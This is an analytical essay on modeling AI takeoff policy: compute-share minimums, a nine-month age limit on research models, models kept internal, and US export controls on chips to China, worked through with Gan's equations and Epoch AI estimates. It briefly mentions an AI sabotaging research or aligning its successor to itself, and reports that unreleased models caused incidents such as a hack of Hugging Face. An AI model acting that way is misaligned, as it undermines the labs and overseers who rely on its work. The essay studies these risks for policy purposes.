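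Evidence from one lab supports the assumptions behind the "growth stops after 12 months" row. In his paper on allocating compute, Gan quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, customers and internal use. Anthropic also buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance, so chips would keep arriving for some time after sales stopped if it could still pay for them. But Anthropic warns in the same filing that its infrastructure could end up poorly suited to its needs, in which case some of the chips that had served customers would be less useful for research.

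The gain to research also depends on how much compute customers were using. Gan reports that, according to Anthropic's accounts, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. If all the rest was research, moving that 27 percent to research would speed it up by about 17 percent, less than half the gain in Gan's scenario. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use about 20 percent of its compute for outside users in 2027, and much more for experiments and synthetic training data. A ban on serving those users would speed up research by about 12 percent. A lab that already uses most of its chips to automate research would gain little research speed from such a ban, and would also lose less revenue.

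### The proposals of August 2026

Unlike a deployment ban, every proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* restricts research in some way but lets companies keep selling AI. Some of the proposals would make companies serve more customers. The paper responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to pace AI development.

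The simplest restriction is a temporary pause in which all compute serves outside customers. After that, the AI Futures Project would choose either minimum shares of compute or an age limit on the AI that does research. For the long run, it prefers a ceiling on each company's assessed risk, which can be modeled properly only if the simulated companies respond to it.

Under the minimum shares, a company would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for transparent safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. "Transparent" means that the company publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors then don't have to decide whether an experiment is really about safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. The AI Futures Project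 would start the safety share at about 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent once the publication rules were working.

Serving customers can also help research. A company could have an outside firm use the company's models to generate training data and then buy that data, or it could train on records of what customers do. The AI Futures Project would therefore prohibit companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. A modeler who assumes that compute used to serve customers adds nothing to capability is assuming that these prohibitions work.

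The age limit would allow AI to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use newer models, so the public would get each model before the company's own researchers could use it in their research. The AI Futures Project thinks this would help society respond. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

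To project the effect of the shares, the AI Futures Project assumes that they begin at the Automated Coder and that the published safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so capability research effectively gets 10 percent. The AI Futures Model, run with the median parameters of two of the project's forecasters, projects a longer takeoff under either rule. With the shares, most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels. The age limit allows faster progress early and slower progress later than the shares do.

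The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a conditional version of the same shift. The proposal would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and talent to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. In a takeoff model, this rule would have no effect until some measure of automated research reached the threshold, so the analyst would have to choose that measure before choosing any shares.

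### Why one rule slows early progress and the other late progress

Gan's law reproduces the contrast with much simpler mathematics. Cutting the research share from 50 percent to 10 percent multiplies research capacity by (0.1/0.5)^(1/2), or 0.447. At full speed, capacity grows by a factor of 2^(18/12) over the takeoff, so the new length T satisfies

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / 0.447 ≈ 5.09.

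This gives T ≈ 28.2 months. A lab that loses four-fifths of its research compute takes only about 56 percent longer to reach TED-AI.

The cut slows the lab most at the beginning, when it takes its first steps beyond the Automated Coder at 45 percent of full speed. The limit then loosens because it is a constant share of a fast-growing stock of chips. By the time the lab nears TED-AI, it is ten months behind schedule and owns far more chips than it would have had at that level of capability without the rule, so a tenth of its compute is enough to move at 80 percent of full speed.

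For the age limit, Gan replaces the current research model in his law with an older one:

dF/dt = φ(F(t − 9)) · (xK)^(1/2).

F(t − 9) is the capability the lab had reached nine months earlier. For the first nine months, the lab relies on models from before the Automated Coder, and Gan assumes these had been improving along the full-speed path. At the start, using the older model slows research by only about 17 percent, because AI had improved little in the previous nine months. Just before TED-AI, research runs 4.4 times slower than it would with the newest model.

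The table gives the resulting dates. Gan reports results for a 21-month lag, and the nine-month figures come from solving his equation with that lag instead.

| Months after the Automated Coder | No rule | Research share of 10% from the start | Research share of 10% from halfway | Nine-month age limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the way to TED-AI | 6.0 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Halfway | 15.1 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
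| TED-AI | 18.0 | 28.2 | 21.0 | 25.6 |
| Time from halfway to TED-AI | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The share cut adds more than nine months to the time spent in the first half of the capability range and less than one month to the time spent in the second. The age limit delays TED-AI less but doubles the time spent in the second half.

The share cut adds more delay early in the takeoff because the share stays constant, not because the rule applies to compute. If the government imposes the same cut at the halfway point, the second half also takes six months. A research share that shrank as AI improved would have some of both effects, and the AI Futures Project recommends adjusting the minimums in response to measured capability. An analyst therefore needs a compute rule's schedule as well as its percentages to determine which part of the takeoff it lengthens.

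The third column also shows how much a late start shortens the delay. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one commenter estimated that a US rule would take four to six years to go from first draft to enforceable, and another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The project's forecasters have median dates for the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030, so a rule that took four to six years could easily arrive after TED-AI. On Gan's figures, a rule that arrived only 15 months late would reduce the delay from ten months to three.

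The age limit is useful to a regulator who doesn't know how fast takeoff will be, because it slows research a lot only if AI is improving very quickly. If AI hardly improves in nine months, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule has little effect. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself.

It may be hard to enforce, though. A blog commenter pointed out that companies keep adjusting models, so it is unclear when training ends. If a small update restarts the clock, companies will avoid updates that might fix safety problems, but if it doesn't, they can keep improving an "old" model. The commenter also worried that capability would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of AI count as research, a distinction the compute shares mostly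 avoid.

### Whether the extra time is useful

The AI Futures Project would rather have extra time late in the takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment and government. It makes an exception for companies with poor security, because spending the extra time while their AIs are less capable limits what competitors can steal or copy.

Gan's numbers show why late time isn't always better. He compares the rules at settings that each use up a year of lead over a rival. The compute minimums are 7.7 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety research, which moves TED-AI to month 30. The age limit is set at a lag of 21 months.

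If safety research achieves nothing, the minimums raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the age limit raises it by 16.8. In that case, both rules only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and the age limit adds exposure when the models are most dangerous. Gan also adjusts each rule to ten versions of how safety research works. The minimums lower the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The age limit's effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall.

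Late delay does well in Gan's model if safety research becomes more productive as AI or compute grows, or if danger continues after TED-AI. The AI Futures Project relies on something like the first condition when it expects smarter AIs to help. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the age limit, because the minimums raise the safety share from 5 to 25 percent, while the age limit alone does not change that share. The AI Futures Project suggests that the age limit could be combined with a minimum for transparent safety research.

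Relative to Gan's starting shares, the minimums also shift 45 percentage points of compute away from capability research, with 20 going to safety and 25 to customers. In his paper on allocation, Gan asks whether the extra safety compute should come from the customers' share instead.

Suppose the lab may reduce the value of the services customers receive during the takeoff by 11.5 percent. If it keeps research at 50 percent of compute and holds all shares constant, it can raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. If it instead devotes more than a third of its compute to safety at the beginning and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point, the chance falls to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Early safety work helps more because, as with an early pause, more of the danger is still ahead. Customers also lose less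 early on because there are fewer chips and weaker models to serve them.

Each of these policies removes more than 17 points of risk in Gan's scenario, but neither delays TED-AI, so neither would show up in a capability curve.

Taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from research if the research chips can serve customers after TED-AI. In that case, customers lose a great deal with every month of delay, so it is better to take some of their compute now. If the chips can't serve customers, customers lose little from delay, and some compute should come from research too. The break-even point in Gan's scenario is a customer share of 63.5 percent after TED-AI.

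The answer also changes if research starts with a large share of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Gan finds that when research's share is above about 64 percent, the cut should come from research whatever happens to the chips later. Anthropic's accounts put at least 73 percent of its 2026 compute spending outside serving paying customers, which suggests the cut should come from research, although this figure includes free users and the company's other internal uses. Gan values services by a formula with strongly diminishing returns, and the break-even point moves a long way when he changes the formula, so his results are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for choosing a specific split.

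### Models that stay inside the lab

A lab can also restrict deployment without a law requiring it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. It reports that both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and some people think the companies should stop training new ones.

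An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other unreleased models caused serious safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

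This situation resembles Davidson's extreme case in that capability runs ahead of what the public can use. But it came about through companies' own decisions, which complicates the baseline. If a lab was going to keep its next model internal anyway, a law against releasing it changes nothing. An analyst who assumes that every new model would have been released immediately will overstate the law's effect.

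Some takeoff models have a single "deployment" variable, such as the share of compute that serves customers or the share of tasks that people have let AI do. Lowering that variable can't represent a policy of keeping a new AI model internal, because the policy changes who may use the AI model without necessarily changing how many chips serve customers. Customers can go on using the previous release while the lab's researchers, or the AI systems doing its research, use the new one. To tell the policies apart, a takeoff model needs to track at least three things.

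| Policy | Best model customers may use | Best model that may do AI research | Compute for capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on commercial use | None | Newest | Rises if the lab moves its chips |
| New models kept internal | Last one released | Newest | Unchanged at first |
| Minimum compute shares | Newest | Newest | Falls to 5 percent |
| Nine-month age limit | Newest | At least nine months old | Unchanged |

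Gan's model already separates the uses of compute, but it gives customers the frontier model at all times. In his formula, a month of service is worth

(10^F · iK)^(1/2),

where iK is the compute that serves customers. To keep new models internal, an analyst can replace F in this formula with the capability of the last release and leave F unchanged in the law of progress.

Suppose the lab releases nothing after the Automated Coder and its compute shares stay the same. TED-AI still arrives in month 18. With the same compute, customers receive 44 percent less value at the halfway point than the newest model would give them, and 68 percent less just before TED-AI. If revenue follows value, the lab will eventually have less money for chips, but it keeps most of its income during the first year, when capability is rising slowly. A ban on all commercial use would cut off that income at once.

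The danger term needs a similar change. In Gan's model, the monthly danger from an existing model, h(F), doesn't depend on who is using it. Keeping a model internal probably lowers this danger, but incidents such as the Hugging Face hack show that it doesn't eliminate it. Internal use exposes a model to fewer malicious customers, but it may give the model access to the lab's code, its chips and the training of its successor. An analyst could use separate danger terms for public and internal use, though nobody has measured their relative sizes.

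## Export controls as shocks to the supply of chips

A government can also try to slow AI in another country by restricting chip exports to it, as the United States has done with China since October 2022. To include such a control in a takeoff model, a forecaster first has to estimate how many chips the other country will end up with.

### The chip-stock equation

Forecasters count chips in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip's processing power into units of Nvidia's H100. If K(t) is the stock of chips inside a country at the end of year t, then

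K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t−1) + L + S + D.

L is the year's legal imports, S is smuggled chips, D is domestic production that stays in the country, and δ is the share of old chips that owners retire. Developers can also rent chips in other countries, so the compute they can use is

U(t) = K(t) + R,

where R is rented foreign capacity.

An import ban lowers L but leaves the existing stock running, so its effect builds up over years. A ban on renting lowers R and can immediately take away compute that developers are already using. Either ban also changes the other terms, because smugglers can charge more, domestic chipmakers find more customers, and developers who can't import chips look for some to rent.

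### AI 2027's forecast for China

The compute forecast behind AI 2027, from April 2025, put the world's AI chips at 10 million H100-equivalents and projected 100 million by December 2027. It estimated that China used 14 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned about 9 percent of the world total. The rest, about a third of China's share, was a guess about smuggling and remote use. The forecast attributed to China half of the compute owned outside the United States and China, because many of those chips were in Malaysia and Singapore and probably served Chinese users or were smuggled into China.

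For 2027, the forecast kept China's share of world compute at 12 or 13 percent. It assumed that the United States would continue to enforce its controls poorly, that smuggling would remain significant, and that Chinese factories would make large numbers of chips about three years behind Nvidia's. Almost all of China's relative gain in the forecast came from devoting more of its compute to developing advanced AI. The portion used for this rose to 90 percent, which took China's advanced AI development from 2 or 3 percent of world compute to 12 percent.

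AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains how these numbers shaped the story. China has 15 percent of the world's compute and starts to concentrate it in 2026, gathering 10 percent of the world total into one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, or 1.5 to 2 times as much as the project. Under Gan's square-root law, this would make the company's research 22 to 41 percent faster than the project's.

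In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion of one of Huawei's large server systems, a commenter objected that the forecast's section on chip production left out China almost completely. Another replied that the forecast included Chinese chips in its estimate of China's share, and that the Huawei system was only about half as cost-efficient as American hardware. Chinese factories produce so few of the world's chips that omitting them barely changes the world total, but D is now one of the largest terms in China's own stock.

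### What later estimates show

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. That implies about 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide and 2 million in China, or 9 percent of the total. AI 2027 forecast 18 million worldwide for the same date. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production records, estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

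These figures count chips inside China, while the forecast's 14 percent also included some that Chinese developers used elsewhere. The forecast could therefore have been right about U, but nobody can check because cloud companies don't publish R. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, says the companies apparently don't report it to the US government either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

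The assumption that China's share stays constant looks weaker for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce 1.5 million chips that year, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If smuggling continues at its 2025 rate of about 480,000 H100-equivalents, China gains roughly 1.4 million. This gain, which excludes smaller Chinese chipmakers and a few legal imports, would increase China's stock by only about 70 percent. By comparison, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has more than tripled each year since 2022.

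China's share of the world's chips is therefore probably falling. If its share is 7 percent and it still pools two-thirds of those chips, the leading American company has 3.2 to 4.3 times as much compute as the Chinese project and does research about twice as fast. The race in *AI 2027* would then be much less close, unless China rented a lot of compute or copied many of the leader's ideas.

Epoch AI has also estimated the computing capacity of a single Chinese site, Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power capacity by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images. They then used Huawei's sales, with a four-month lag, to infer which chips the buildings contain. They estimate that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 36,000 to 141,000), about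 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI's customs figures imply that China has received about a seventh as much compute as the United States, so the 7 percent should not be read as a comparison of the two countries. Horinger is more useful as evidence about pooling compute. It is one of China's largest sites but holds only about 4 percent of the chips the country had at the end of 2025, so a national project with two-thirds of China's compute would have to connect many such sites.

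A large building does not mean a large supply of chips either. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai has finished a site that uses only domestic chips and has switched on part of it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists Huawei's campus at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. At the same density, a 1-gigawatt site would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei will produce this year.

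### Smuggled chips and Chinese substitutes

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate has a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents because it combines two uncertain methods. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted and adjusts for undetected cases, based on a guess that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

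SemiAnalysis has a higher figure. Its data, as summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. AI 2027's forecast assumed that each H100-equivalent made in 2024 or 2025 needs 0.75 to 1 kilowatt, which would make 1.5 gigawatts equal to 1.5 to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is around or above the top of Epoch AI's range, though some of the difference could be chips that arrived in 2026.

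Chinese chips are better substitutes for Nvidia's in running models than in training them. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But Epoch AI's report on Huawei says that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

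A modeler could give Ascend chips less weight in training than in serving customers. But even a chip that can only serve customers helps research if it frees an Nvidia chip for experiments. Ascend's weakness in training would hold back China's developers only after they had moved all their Nvidia chips from serving customers to research.

### A control that halves imports

Suppose China has 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, retires 10 percent of its stock each year, and would import 1 million a year by all routes without an export control. The control halves those imports from 2026. Chinese factories make 0.9 million in 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. After that, their output either doubles every year or stays the same.

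| End of year | Chips missing because of the control | Loss if domestic output doubles yearly | Loss if domestic output stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.50 million | 14% | 14% |
| 2027 | 0.95 million | 15% | 18% |
| 2028 | 1.36 million | 13% | 21% |
| 2029 | 1.72 million | 10% | 22% |
| 2030 | 2.05 million | 7% | 23% |

The number of missing chips rises every year, whether China's domestic output doubles annually or stays flat. Domestic growth makes the loss a smaller share of the total but doesn't replace the missing chips, because Chinese factories would have made the same chips without the control. By the end of 2030, the control has put China less than two months behind its original path if domestic output doubles every year, and about 21 months behind if it stays flat.

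Epoch AI's projections for Huawei fall between the two cases. Doubling gives 14.4 million in 2030, within the 12 to 18 million Epoch AI calculates under optimistic assumptions. But Epoch AI expects only about 1 million in 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in most AI chips. The loss would then grow for several years before shrinking.

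Export controls affect research less than they affect the stock of chips. Under Gan's law, a 15 percent smaller chip stock slows research by about 8 percent. Barnett argued that export controls are unlikely to slow a rival's algorithmic progress, since the rival probably has enough hardware already.

So far the example has assumed that the control doesn't affect domestic production. Suppose instead that it raises Chinese output by 10 percent from 2028, once new factories are ready. If output was doubling anyway, the extra chips make up the whole loss during 2030, and China ends that year with about 0.3 million more H100-equivalents than it would have had without the control. If output was flat, the increase only reduces the 2030 loss from 23 to 20 percent.

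Little of this response can come quickly. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has dropped plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China. This kept some chips in China, but Huawei already sells everything it makes, so it can't replace lost imports until it has more factories or more memory.

### Rules that keep changing

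The worked example has a single cut that never changes. The real controls have changed repeatedly, and they haven't always affected the same term.

| Date | Change | Term most affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts exports of advanced AI chips | Legal imports |
| October 2023 | US tightens the restrictions | Legal imports |
| December 2024 | US controls cut off foreign HBM | Domestic production |
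| April 2025 | US requires licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules | Legal imports |
| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction, and China then limits H20 imports itself | Legal imports |
| August 2026 | China admits its first H200s, a more powerful Nvidia chip, case by case | Legal imports |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access and sales to five more countries | Rented capacity and smuggling |

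Relaxing an American rule has not restored China's chip imports. In July 2026, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began the next month, but most of the chips that the US had licensed for each company still had to stay outside the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. Legal imports are therefore limited by whichever government, American or Chinese, is stricter at the time, and a model that includes only American policy will predict a recovery that doesn't happen.

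The November 2026 rule restricts the other routes. It requires a license for chips in data centers anywhere in the world that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American buyers. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access.

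SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. AI 2027's forecast put the total cost of owning an H100-equivalent at $20,000 in 2026. At that price, $12.58 billion would pay for about 630,000 of them, nearly a third of the chips in China at the end of 2025. The conversion is crude, because a contract may cover only part of a chip's life and includes the cloud company's profit. Delayed business may also come back once the licenses arrive.

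The US government was loosening one control while tightening others. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that the same official had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Recording the month as a tightening would give L the wrong sign.

Chinese firms also prepared for the December 2024 rule by stockpiling more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before it took effect, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make almost twice as many in 2026. An analyst who modeled the rule as an immediate cut would have expected output to fall in 2025. More than a third of the 2026 total, measured in compute, depends on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Much of the rule's effect may therefore not appear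 until 2027, more than two years after the rule began.

Smuggling responds faster. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled from 2024 to 2025, partly because the H20 restriction increased demand for smuggled chips. A modeler can represent stockpiling by adding a store of memory that production draws down, and smuggling by making S rise when L falls. A model that only cuts chip supply by a single percentage omits both effects, though neither is difficult to add.

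### How much Chinese investment owes to the controls

If the controls caused China to build chip factories that it wouldn't otherwise have built, later production will offset part of the supply China loses today. An analysis by the think tank CSIS, summarized by Agent Scout (2026), projects that domestic chipmakers will hold 50 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2026, up from about 10 percent in 2023. It says the controls sped up this change. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production.

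Market share is weak evidence for this, though. If Chinese firms sell 100 chips in China and foreign firms sell 900, a control that cuts foreign sales to 100 raises the domestic share from 10 to 50 percent, even though Chinese firms sell no more chips than before. Huawei's output has grown a lot, but some of that growth came from foreign memory it had stockpiled.

A better argument is that export controls help Huawei learn from its customers. Chinese labs that can't buy enough Nvidia chips have to run their models on Huawei's Ascend chips, where they find faults in the software and give Huawei an early view of new model designs. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's chips much more useful than their specifications suggest, but that the process is still at an early stage.

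SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that Beijing plans for the long term and wants its own supply of compute whatever Washington does. It compares this to the 2010s, when China forced out Google and built up its own internet companies. Beijing has also kept out Nvidia's H20 and H200 at times when the United States was willing to sell them, which supports this view. If China would have protected its chipmakers anyway, a modeler should attribute most of their growth to the baseline and little of it to the controls.

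Controls on memory and on the machines that print circuits also hold Chinese chipmakers back by making their chips harder to produce, while controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese ones. Epoch AI expects the machine controls to keep China's leading chip manufacturer from making anything denser than 5-nanometer-class chips until at least the end of the decade. An analyst should model the two kinds of control separately because they push D in opposite directions.

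Some supporters of the controls think the growth of China's chip industry is the wrong way to judge them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about access to the compute needed for advanced AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Even if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, China could still be short of compute if takeoff comes before then.

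No one has observed Chinese investment without the controls. The American relaxations of 2025 and 2026 might have provided a test. If the controls were the main reason for buying Ascend chips, orders for them should fall when Nvidia's chips become available. But Beijing limited the imports, so most buyers never had the choice. ByteDance and Tencent now have a limited choice, and their next orders from Huawei would be better evidence than any market share.

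## Regulation by one country in models of a single world economy

When a country restricts its own labs instead of another country's chip supply, an analyst has to work out how AI development continues elsewhere, which *GATE* cannot show. The model has only one planner and one stock of compute, so an American law can enter it only as a law for the whole world, or as a weaker worldwide law scaled to the American share of compute.

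Suppose a country with 70 percent of the world's compute, close to the American share, makes its labs halve the compute they use for research. The world's research compute falls by 50 percent if the analyst applies the rule worldwide, and by 35 percent if the analyst scales it by the country's share. Under Gan's square-root law, research then runs at 71 percent of its old speed in the first case and 81 percent in the second. A takeoff that would have lasted 18 months lasts 22.1 months in the first case and 20.5 months in the second.

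The scaled version is wrong here because it treats the world's chips as if they all belonged to one lab, whereas the frontier depends on whoever is ahead. If the regulated country stays ahead, the frontier slows by as much as that country does, and the other 30 percent of the chips only help others catch up. Even a single rival with all of that 30 percent would move at 65 percent (√(0.3/0.7)) of the leader's unrestricted speed at the same capability. The restricted leader still moves at 71 percent, so the rival never overtakes it.

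With a stricter rule it does. The table gives the speed of the frontier as a percentage of its unrestricted speed.

| Cut in the country's research compute | Rule applied worldwide | Rule scaled by share | Frontier while the country leads | Frontier once the rival leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 81% | 71% | Rival never leads |
| 80% | 45% | 66% | 45% | 65% |
| 100% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 65% |

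If the leading country stops completely, the frontier stays where it is until the rival catches up, then advances at the rival's pace. Neither edit can produce that path. Whether the rival overtakes the leader also depends on its size. With 10 percent of the world's compute, roughly China's share, it would do so only if the leader cut its research compute by more than 86 percent.

An analyst can't scale a cap on training runs by the regulating country's share, because automation in GATE depends on the largest training run in the world, not on a sum across countries. If the United States caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and a foreign lab trains at 10²⁷, the largest run is 10²⁷. The analyst would have to set the model's cap at the size of the largest foreign run, which GATE can't forecast.

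### When research and chips move abroad

Scaling by share also assumes that none of the restricted research moves to another country. If a fraction r of it continues elsewhere, the 35 percent cut becomes 35 × (1 − r) percent. This correction still leaves out who continues the research. An American company that builds its next data center in Canada is still at the frontier, so frontier progress hardly slows unless the rule also covers the company's work abroad. If the chips or researchers go to a rival, the rule speeds up the rival. These cases are indistinguishable in a model with one stock of compute.

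Activity can also shift without anyone relocating, because chips become cheaper for everyone else. GATE's formula for the cost of rapid expansion can be used to estimate the size of this effect. With the illustrative values used earlier (a = 1, χ = 3), a world about to double its compute in a year pays $2.33 per dollar of hardware. If the regulated country, which makes 70 percent of the purchases, then buys half as much and other buyers spend the same money as before, those buyers get 23 percent more hardware. World purchases fall by 28 percent instead of 35, so the lower price offsets a fifth of the cut. Export controls would keep some of the cheaper chips out of China, but not out of other countries.

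### A leader and a follower

The obvious repair is to give the rival its own equation. Gan does this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The leader's capability, F, follows the law of progress from earlier sections, and the follower's capability, F_B, rises at the rate

dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0).

The first term is the follower's own research, where a is its starting speed, measured at the capability of the Automated Coder. The follower's research capacity grows as e^(γt), doubling every 12 months like the leader's, and φ makes research more productive as the follower's AI improves. The second term is diffusion, or what the follower learns from the leader. It closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap each month and stops if the follower gets ahead.

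Gan sets a and δ using the AI Futures Project's judgments that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. He takes a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. With the values that fit, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research produces only as much progress as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would.

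It may seem odd that a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The reason is that diffusion fades as the gap closes. On its own it would halve the gap every six and a half months and never close it, so the follower has to cover the last stretch by its own research. Gan's Proposition 1 gives the catch-up time when research speeds are constant:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ,

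where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. In the calibration u is about 4.4, which gives 16 months. The follower's growing chip stock and improving AI bring this down to 12.

The 81 percent figure is therefore inferred from two guesses. With constant speeds and the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead 58 percent.

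Proposition 2 covers a leader that slows down without stopping. If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap drifts toward (v − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower eventually overtakes only if v is below a and both countries keep going long enough. In the full calibration, the leader can cut research from 50 percent of its compute to about 0.86 percent and still stay in front. At 0.5 percent, it loses the lead after about 20 months. Near the minimum share, however, the follower is so close behind that the leader has almost no time to react.

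### How much China depends on American progress

The six-month lag is easier to check, and it is a reasonable middle value, though perhaps slightly short. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (Digital Watch) reports that a US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model in July 2026. The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

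Nobody has observed the catch-up time, because American labs have never stopped. scaling01 also projects when Chinese models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with central estimates of 8.6 to 11 months after its release. This seems to support a catch-up time longer than the lag, but the projection extends a Chinese trend from years when American labs kept publishing and releasing better models. If diffusion matters as much as Gan's calibration implies, the same progress would take longer if American labs had halted.

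The share of progress that comes from diffusion is more contentious. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that such a steady lag fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation. The steadiness alone proves little, because in Gan's model a follower with half the leader's compute and no diffusion also stays exactly six months behind, repeating the leader's path. The institute's stronger argument is that China has far fewer than half as many chips as the leader.

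Toner (2026) told the Senate that distillation helps Chinese companies but that several other factors are at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese engineers. This doesn't directly contradict the 81 percent, because some of the other factors Toner lists, such as cyber intrusions and insider threats, would also count as diffusion in Gan's equation, though innovation would not.

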